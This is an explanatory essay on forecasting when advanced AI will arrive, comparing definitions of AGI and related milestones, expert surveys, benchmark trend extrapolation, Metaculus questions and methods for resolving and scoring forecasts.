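# Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive: definitions, expert judgement and benchmark trends

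## What an AI timeline forecast consists of

An AI timeline forecast gives the probabilities that a stated AI capability or effect will exist by particular dates. Forecasters mainly estimate these probabilities by asking experts for their judgement or by extending trends in the measured results of AI systems. As of late 2026, the two approaches produce headline dates about twenty years apart.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, provided that it arrives before 2100. AGI loosely means AI at or above human level across most cognitive work. Researchers in the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*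 (2026).

Forecasts based on trends give much nearer dates, but for a narrower milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that forecasting group, moved his 50% date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches this milestone when a frontier AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A later update from the group brought the dates slightly nearer again. One of its calculations gives mid-2027, and Brendan Halstead, another member, gives a 60% chance of January 2030 or earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power fell in between in early 2026, with central estimates in the 2030s.

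The gap between mid-2028 and 2050 is a poor measure of how much the two forecasts disagree, because the dates are for different events and depend on different conditions.

### The four parts

A complete forecast has an event, a probability for each date, evidence for those probabilities, and a rule for judging the outcome. The AGI question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a good example because it has all four.

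The event is a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The probabilities from the median expert are 80% that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The evidence is the panelists' own judgement in April and May 2026. As for the rule, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the LEAP panelists agree that it exists. Forecasters call the settling of a question its resolution, and the written rules for it the resolution criteria. (Strictly speaking, then, the panelists are forecasting a future vote of their own panel. Usually that will track the arrival of AGI, but it isn't the same event.)

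Many public forecasts lack one of these parts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions, which is a better habit than most forecasters have. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so to grade it next autumn he will have to decide what he meant by it.

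Other forecasts don't include a probability. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts warn that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both agree with that statement.

If a definition of AGI doesn't say who or what decides when it has been met, researchers can disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The poll was small, so I wouldn't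 rely on the exact percentages.

Still, these researchers read the same words in the same month and disagreed about whether the event had already happened. The question "when will AGI arrive?" has no shared answer until someone has the job of deciding whether it has arrived.

A forecast should also carry the date of its evidence, because evidence becomes outdated. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the ESPAI results behind the 2042 figure. The researchers answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026, so the figure doesn't account for anything AI systems did in between. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist, and that readers should treat the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

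### What a single date leaves out

Let T be the year in which the event happens. The cumulative distribution F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the probability that the event has happened by the end of year t, so it never falls as t increases. The median is the first year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The mode, or most likely year, is the year in which F(t) increases the most from the year before, so that F(t) − F(t − 1) is largest.

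Here is an invented example. At the end of 2026 a forecaster gives some event an 80% chance of ever happening, and spreads that 80% over the coming years. These are a few rows from the forecast:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by then | Chance that it has happened by then, if it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2031 | 8% (the highest of any year) | 24% | 30% |
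| 2035 | 3% | 40% | 50% |
| 2039 | 2% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Ever | – | 80% | 100% |

From the same beliefs, the forecaster could announce 2029 (by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened), 2031 (the most likely year), 2035 (the median if the event ever happens) or 2039 (the median allowing for the chance that it never does). The forecaster could say "in five years", meaning the most likely year, while thinking there is a 76% chance that the event won't have happened by then. Someone else could use the same phrase to mean a median, or a 10% chance that seemed worth a warning.

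The mode comes before the median here because the distribution has a long right tail. The probability rises quickly to a peak, then falls slowly over many decades. AI forecasts often have this shape, and a member of the AI Futures Project describes the group's distribution as skewed in this way. The skew matters for how people read *AI 2027*, the group's detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario followed the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

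Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2023 round of ESPAI put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A journalist could put either year in a headline. Careful reviewers also make mistakes. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a March 2025 review by 80,000 Hours, traces how the AGI forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus fell from 50 years away, but calls that starting figure a "mean" in a caption and a "median" in the text. Its summary table then compares groups by their 25% dates, so Metaculus is listed at 2027, although its 50% date was 2031.

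The mean is the worst way to reduce a forecast to one year. To compute it, a forecaster multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results, but the 20% on "never" in the example has no year to multiply by. If "never" counts as infinitely far away, even a 1% chance of it makes the mean infinite.

Averaging across people has a related problem, because there is no limit to how distant a year someone can name. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* One group of respondents was asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

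Adamczewski advises reporting two points on the curve instead of the median alone. His combined estimate of when machines could automate all tasks or occupations gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A single date would not show that 55-year spread.

### Dates with conditions attached

The last column of the invented table is the one comparable to LEAP's 2050, because both are medians that assume the event happens. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the chance that the event happens at all removes that assumption. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, the expert figures become 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 points puts that year at around 2057.

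This conversion is rough because it combines the median answers to separate questions, and perhaps no single expert on the panel holds that combination of views. Still, someone who quotes "AGI by 2050" as the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving is off by several years. If the experts had given AGI less than a 50% chance of ever arriving, their conditional median could still have been 2050, but they would have had no unconditional median.

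A condition can also concern the state of the world. The ESPAI question assumes that science continues without disruption. The AI Futures Project now gives its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Its members had previously been unclear about this, even among themselves, and chose the condition because they thought it more informative than guessing at the odds of various slowdowns. That is reasonable, but a reader who expects regulation to slow development has to add the delay themselves, and has no equivalent of LEAP's 80% to multiply by.

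### Method and target

An expert-based forecast takes its dates from people's judgement, which may be collected through a survey, a panel or a forecasting platform. These people include AI researchers and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark-based forecast extends the trend in measured scores and uses a chosen score as a proxy for the event being forecast.

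These labels describe the method. What the forecast is about is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur:

| | Target: a test score | Target: a broad capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Method: judgement** | Forecasting Research Institute: experts give a 50% chance by 2030 that an AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | Forecasting Research Institute: experts expect AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
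| **Method: trend** | AI Futures Project: an index of AI capabilities stands at 161 and gains 15 points a year, which would make it 176 a year later | AI Futures Project: an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, if progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* |

Both cells in the top row come from the same people and the same survey. The 8-hour target comes from a benchmark by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and rates them by the length of task they can complete (their "time horizon"). Experts expected AI to reach that target in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050, while superforecasters said 2028 and 2047. Changing the target while keeping the method fixed therefore moves the date by about two decades, nearly as much as the gap between LEAP's AGI date and Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder. Different targets may not explain all of that gap, since Sarma and colleagues find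 that people who share both definitions and information still disagree substantially. But comparing an expert's date for AGI with a trend-based date for automated coding changes both the target and the method, so the difference alone doesn't show that experts are slow or that extrapolating trends is naive.

The bottom row still depends on judgement. Extending a line through past scores gives a date for any score, so someone has to decide which score counts as the event. For the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite one would. Partly for that reason, the group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift instead, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

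Kokotajlo's simple version of the calculation assumes that uplift is 2x today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The group's full model implies a threshold closer to 32x, which would lengthen this to 25 months. The starting point matters far more. Starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound on today's uplift, it would take about 44 months. All three inputs are his own estimates, drawn from staff surveys, a METR study and the opinions of colleagues.

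Forecasters use judgement again after running the model. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because it felt too confident. Another member of the AI Futures Project had later dates than Kokotajlo, and guessed that the biggest reason outside the model's parameters was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

Forecasting starts with choosing an event and writing the criteria for it. The next steps are questioning experts, extending benchmark trends and working out what a test score implies about real capability. The last steps are judging the outcomes, scoring past forecasts and using that record to combine the expert and benchmark evidence.

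## Choosing the event to forecast

To define "advanced AI" as an event that can be dated, a forecaster has to decide which tasks the system must do, whether those include physical work, and whether it must outperform average workers, strong professionals or the best in the world. The forecaster also has to decide how often the system may fail, how much it may cost, and whether it only has to exist or must be on sale or in wide use. Most published definitions specify only some of these criteria.

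### The definitions in use

Respondents to the ESPAI survey forecast two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Sandkühler and colleagues define it, arrives when machines working without human help can do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines that beat human workers on both quality and cost in every occupation. Both definitions exclude aspects of work in which being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents have consistently put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, even though the two should nearly coincide because occupations consist of tasks.

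LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work but sets a high standard for other work. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the system with a 90th-percentile professional "based on 2025 performance". Professionals now work with AI, so without a fixed year, each new model would also improve their performance, and an AI system would have to beat people who were using that same system.

In Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) quote the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition could include physical work, but they doubt OpenAI meant it to, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

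Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. These two events could happen decades apart.

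The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone is much narrower because it covers only coding at a frontier AI company. The criterion compares losing the company's programmers with losing its AI, so an AI system could meet it without being able to do every part of a programmer's job.

| Event | Tasks | Physical work | Humans to beat | Cost limit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Included | "Human workers" | Below human cost | Feasible |
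| FAOL | Every occupation | Included | "Human workers" | Below human cost | Feasible |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 5 times human cost | On sale |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Unclear | "Humans" | None | Unclear |
| Automated Coder | Coding at a frontier AI company | Excluded | All the company's programmers | None | In use at the company |
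| Transformative AI | None named | Unclear | None | None | Society has changed |

A single word in these definitions can change whether a system counts as AGI. An AI system that met LEAP's standard in 499 occupations out of 500 would not be AGI, because the definition covers "every" such occupation. The same system would easily meet a definition based on "most economically valuable work", at least if physical work doesn't count.

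None of the six definitions gives a success rate, although disagreements are often about reliability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues reply that this breadth isn't enough if a model's code or mathematics isn't reliably correct.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

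Sarma and colleagues at RAND divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. Capability existence begins when a system first has the ability in question, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

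History gives little guidance on how long the gaps will be. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Software spreads faster than electric motors, but a company that gives its staff a chatbot hasn't yet reorganised its work around the technology.

HLMI and FAOL come before the first of these stages. The survey's instruction to respondents was "Think feasibility, not adoption", and FAOL requires only that someone could build the machines. In the survey's questions about narrower tasks, a task counts as feasible if a lab with as many resources as any would need under a year to build a system that does it. LEAP's AGI falls between capability and deployment, since a product can be on sale without many people using it.

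Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should cover what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Otherwise laws and social attitudes could delay the date of AGI's arrival even if the technology were ready. But performance in practice can fall short of that potential. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in principle and perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people couldn't write prompts that produced its best images.

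### How two frameworks score a system

Levels of AGI sorts systems by breadth, which is either narrow or general, and by performance. "Emerging" systems do as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Exceptional" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so only fluent, literate adults count for English writing. A general system gets the level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they were Competent only at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. The 2025 update of the paper kept that rating, according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*

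Morris and colleagues don't supply a benchmark or specify what share of tasks a system must pass, saying only that it is probably very high but below 100%. The share chosen can change a system's rating. For example, a system might reach the 90th percentile on 70 out of 100 tasks, reach the 50th but not the 90th on another 15, and do only slightly better than an unskilled person on the last 15. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system is Expert. If it means 80%, the system is Competent, since it reaches the 50th percentile on 85 tasks. If it means 90%, the system is only Emerging.

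The division into narrow and general AI is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for this reason and proposed five levels of generality instead.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, produce a percentage. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To test for this, they adapt the tests that psychologists use on people and group them into ten abilities, based on a standard model of human cognition called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%:

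| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total hides GPT-5's most important weakness, which is that it scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but adding up the scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If the total were ten times the lowest of the ten scores, GPT-5 would get 0%. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores. Reaching 90% by 2028 may therefore be a very different event to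 forecast from reaching 100% by then.

Anyone can grade a system this way by hand, but different graders may give different totals. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a forecaster who wants to start from the models of late 2026 would have to grade them independently.

### How definitions slip

People who write a careful definition can still change it when they repeat it. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the LEAP results describes AGI as a commercial system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", but the survey question was about the 90th percentile. The footnote's event is harder to reach, because in an occupation with 10,000 people, about 1,000 are at or above the 90th percentile and only one is the best. But the footnote also drops the cost limit and no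 longer requires success in every occupation, which makes the event easier to reach. We can't know whether the panelists would have given it an earlier or later date.

The RAND report misdescribes two of the events that ESPAI respondents were asked to date. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions were to consider only feasibility. The summary correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. A later chapter, however, attaches the ESPAI results to a definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". ESPAI respondents would presumably have given an earlier date for this easier milestone.

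Language models drafted most of the RAND report's prose. The human team lists conflated concepts among the errors it had to correct, and it may have missed these two. But the Forecasting Research Institute's footnote is about its own survey, so it is safest to check the question that respondents saw.

### One claim in several versions

"AI can do a remote software engineer's job" could describe several different events. On a generous reading, it means that some AI system can complete most of a median engineer's coding tasks at least half the time, at any price. Evidence from 2026 supports the claim on this reading. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites the use of AI to translate Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If the best systems usually failed on a random sample of ordinary tasks from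 companies' backlogs, that would be evidence against the claim.

If the event is AI doing a software engineer's whole job instead of coding alone, AI must also find out what customers need and remember why the team made a decision six months ago. The Bun translation is weaker evidence for this event, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is evidence that AI can't yet do the whole job, although newer models may do better. An AI system that worked in a real team for several months without needing the project repeatedly explained would be strong evidence that AI can.

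If the claim requires 80% success on the original coding tasks, the verdict depends on how long those tasks are. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR's May 2026 update estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This supports the claim if the tasks take a couple of hours, but not if they take a week. Errors also compound when tasks depend on one another. At 80% success per task, and assuming failures are independent, the chance of completing five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, compared with 95% at 99% success per task. Engineers make mistakes too, so the fairest test would compare their error rate with the AI's after both had a chance to check their work.

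Comparing the AI with a 90th-percentile engineer instead of a median one requires a blind review, in which experts judge code without knowing who wrote it. The speed of the Bun translation is impressive by any human standard, but it doesn't show that the AI would beat a strong engineer at designing a new system.

If the AI must also cost no more than the engineer, forecasters need evidence of its full cost, including the time people spend checking its work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, an AI system that costs 20 times as much as an engineer would meet LEAP's limit of 5 times after one year and match the engineer's cost after about 2.2 years (log 20 / log 4). So if the estimate holds, a cost limit delays this event by only a few years. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced AI might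 need much more computing power, which would lengthen the delay.

Dropping the word "remote" could bring physical work, such as installing servers, into the job. Evidence about coding would then not be enough, because the forecast would also depend on progress in robotics.

It also matters which stage of AI's arrival is being forecast. METR's result for a preview of Mythos is evidence that a capability exists, but it doesn't show that customers can buy it. Evidence of wide use would be companies giving AI the work they used to give engineers. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles programmers' speed counts against this having happened, since it describes engineers who still have their jobs. To detect a transformation of the labour market, forecasters would look at engineers' pay and employment across the economy, though a fall in either could have other causes.

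### Which event suits which purpose

Safety planners need an event that comes early. LEAP's AGI is a poor choice for them, because a dangerous system could do harm while a company was using it for its own research, long before it went on sale. Some of the related milestones that Hendrycks and colleagues define would suit them better. "Pandemic AI" can engineer new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. Either could arrive before AGI. Several leading AI companies already tie their safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities. The Automated Coder is also useful as an early sign that AI may soon speed up AI research.

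For labour policy, Sarma and colleagues suggest following measured economic effects, which give governments more time to observe and adjust. That seems right for unemployment benefits, but education takes longer to adjust. Someone who starts a four-year degree in late 2026 will finish in 2030, so responding only after job losses appear in the statistics could be too late. Forecasts for individual occupations, using LEAP's standard for each, would help more than a forecast of FAOL, which only gives the date for the last occupation.

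Investors care most about price, sales and profit. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. This is a good argument against using profit to measure intelligence, but investors may still want a forecast of profit.

The choice of event affects decisions as well as forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

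### Is AGI too vague to forecast?

A sceptic could argue against forecasting AGI at all, because the word doesn't refer to any one event. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) has a table of competing definitions. One describes intelligence that is "flexible and general" and about as reliable as a human's, while another requires AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system can be far past one of these thresholds and far short of another. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that he never defined it.

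A forecaster with a precise definition of advanced AI may still be unable to tell how close current systems are to meeting it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

A vague word can still be given a precise definition. People use "recession" loosely too, but an economist can forecast two consecutive quarters of falling output. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes judging each claim about AGI by the definition that the claimant has declared. The systems that researchers tested in 2025 clearly fail the "well-educated adult" definition, which requires them to match people across the whole range of abilities. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* forecasts AGI by examining each ability in which models still fall short. Visual processing and continual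 learning appear to be the hardest that remain.

This reply works for the definitions in the table that have clear thresholds, but not for forecasts that just say "AGI". The sceptic is still right that precise thresholds are partly arbitrary. Nothing special happens when an AI system goes from 89% of a job's tasks to 90%. A forecaster can test how much this matters by asking for dates at 50%, 75% and 90% of tasks. If the three dates are within a few years of each other, the exact threshold matters little, but if they are decades apart, a single date for AGI will mislead people however carefully the term is defined.

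## Writing criteria for when the event has happened

A forecaster who has chosen a precise definition of AGI still needs a way to tell whether a system meets it. Forecasters have used lists of tests, the opinion of one named person, votes by a panel, and the terms of a contract or bet. Each replaces "has AGI arrived?" with a question that someone can settle, but the answer can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with AGI.

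### Lists of tests

Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions of this kind. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The word "weakly" came later. An early version had the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*

The harder question is about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a betting site, includes the Turing test that a system must pass, and Longterm Wiki lists the other tests. In both questions, a single system has to pass all four tests:

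| Question | Test | Have AI systems passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people | No confirmed pass |
| Weakly general | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Probably could |
| Weakly general | The 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Probably could, except for the limit on training data |
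| Weakly general | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No confirmed pass |
| General | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine | No confirmed pass |
| General | Assembling a model car | No confirmed pass |
| General | MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects | Probably could |
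| General | Interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS | Probably could |

The "probably" entries are inferences from other results. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so the models of late 2026 should be able to handle pronouns and school mathematics. The February 2025 post that Longterm Wiki summarises described AI as lagging in both robotics and coding, but the Bun translation shows that the coding part is out of date.

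An AI system could get every SAT problem right and still not count if its training data included more than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the web has probably exceeded that limit, but companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a model has met the condition.

The Turing tests are harder to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argues that the Loebner test is the hardest of the weak question's four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. It is also unclear whether anyone will ever hold the Loebner test. In March 2025, Metaculus resolved a separate question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous".

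Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was still open in October 2025, with a median forecast of May 2029. Under its rules, an AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, half of the judges only need to rate the AI as more human than one of them.

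Even a chatbot that is cleverer than all the people taking part in the test could find it difficult to pass as human. A judge could ask it how to make a chemical weapon, and its polite refusal would reveal that it is an AI. A company could train a model to act more like a person, but it has little commercial reason to do so, or to measure how fast the model learns an Atari game from 1984. The typical problem with a list of tests is that its writers choose tasks that are hard for AI at the time, and years later nobody runs some of them.

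The weak question's rules reduce this problem by accepting a "confident credible statement" from developers that their system could pass. If people disagree about a system, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The rules also require the system to be "unified", so a company can't just combine four specialised programs. For example, the system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. But people can dispute what counts as "unified" now that chatbots routinely use other programs as tools.

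### How the Metaculus dates have moved

In October 2022, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the harder one. They have since moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
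| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus forecasters moved the weak question's median date back by 16 months, to a later date, between August 2025 and July 2026, although benchmark scores rose throughout that period. By late October 2026, they had moved it almost a year earlier.

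The forecasters have left little explanation for the change. Metaculus users can propose "key factors" for a question and vote on them. In October 2025, the two with the most votes on Anthony's question were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a general shift towards later dates in the second half of 2025. That fits the direction of the change, but we still don't know what these forecasters were thinking.

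It is normal for forecasts to move somewhat later even when nobody becomes more pessimistic. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the weak question a 25% chance of resolving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. A straight line between the first two points gives about 36% by 26 July 2026, when the question was still open.

Suppose the forecasters took this to mean that no system had met the criteria, and learned nothing else all year. They should then have removed the 36% and scaled up the remaining 64%. Their new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 68% (36% plus half of 64%), around July 2029. A smoother curve would give a date some months earlier. The actual median in July 2026 was 23 August 2028, earlier than either. So the forecasters may well have become more optimistic, even though their median moved later.

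Another oddity of the October 2026 forecast is that its lower quartile was 23 September 2026, about a month in the past. Taken at face value, this means the forecasters thought there was a 25% chance that some system had already met the criteria. That is possible, because the official date will be the date the system was first publicly described, which may be long before anyone agrees that it qualifies. Some of the forecasts may also have been out of date.

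### A named judge

Instead of listing tests, a forecaster can ask what a particular person will say. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median answers:

| Forecasters | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
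|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A judge can take into account things that nobody thought of in 2022, so the question won't become obsolete in the way that an Atari test can. But participants then have to forecast the judge's behaviour as well as AI. The chance that Bostrom says yes is

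P(yes) = P(AGI) × P(yes, if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(yes, if it doesn't).

A survey after the tournament suggests that the choice of criterion matters. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Yet in the tournament they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

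Both numbers can be right if Bostrom would call something AGI that falls short of the survey's definition. Suppose that all of the 13% probability falls before 2050 and that Bostrom would certainly say yes if AGI met that definition. There would still have to be about a 9% chance that he would say yes when it hadn't been met, since 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.09 is roughly 0.205. If less than 13% falls before 2050, that chance would have to be higher.

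This calculation is rough because the follow-up survey had 78 superforecasters, the Bostrom question had about 30, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. Whether or not they are, the 20.5% isn't a good estimate of the chance that machines will be able to replace human workers by 2050.

The participants also spent months discussing these questions in teams. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers about Bostrom fell by 42%, while that of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled. There were only five AI experts, so one or two people changing their minds could have caused the increase. Still, discussion didn't bring the experts to agree on what Bostrom would say.

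A single judge may also change their standards, lose interest or die. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question about what he will have said by 2100 needs a rule for how to resolve it once he is no longer available.

### Panel votes and reciprocal scoring

In panel-vote resolution, also called intersubjective resolution, a named group later decides the answer to a question, so the answer doesn't depend on one person. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method for LEAP's AGI question. It suits events that people can recognise but can't easily measure, and it lets the institute score forecasts that it couldn't otherwise score.

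But a vote in 2050 can't be used to reward good forecasters today. For its long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues set out in 2021. Forecasters predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters considering the same question, and they score better the closer they get to it.

Suppose the other group's median forecast for an event is 20%. A forecaster who predicted 25% has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and one who predicted 60% has a squared error of 0.16. The organisers can compute both scores as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the event is decades away.

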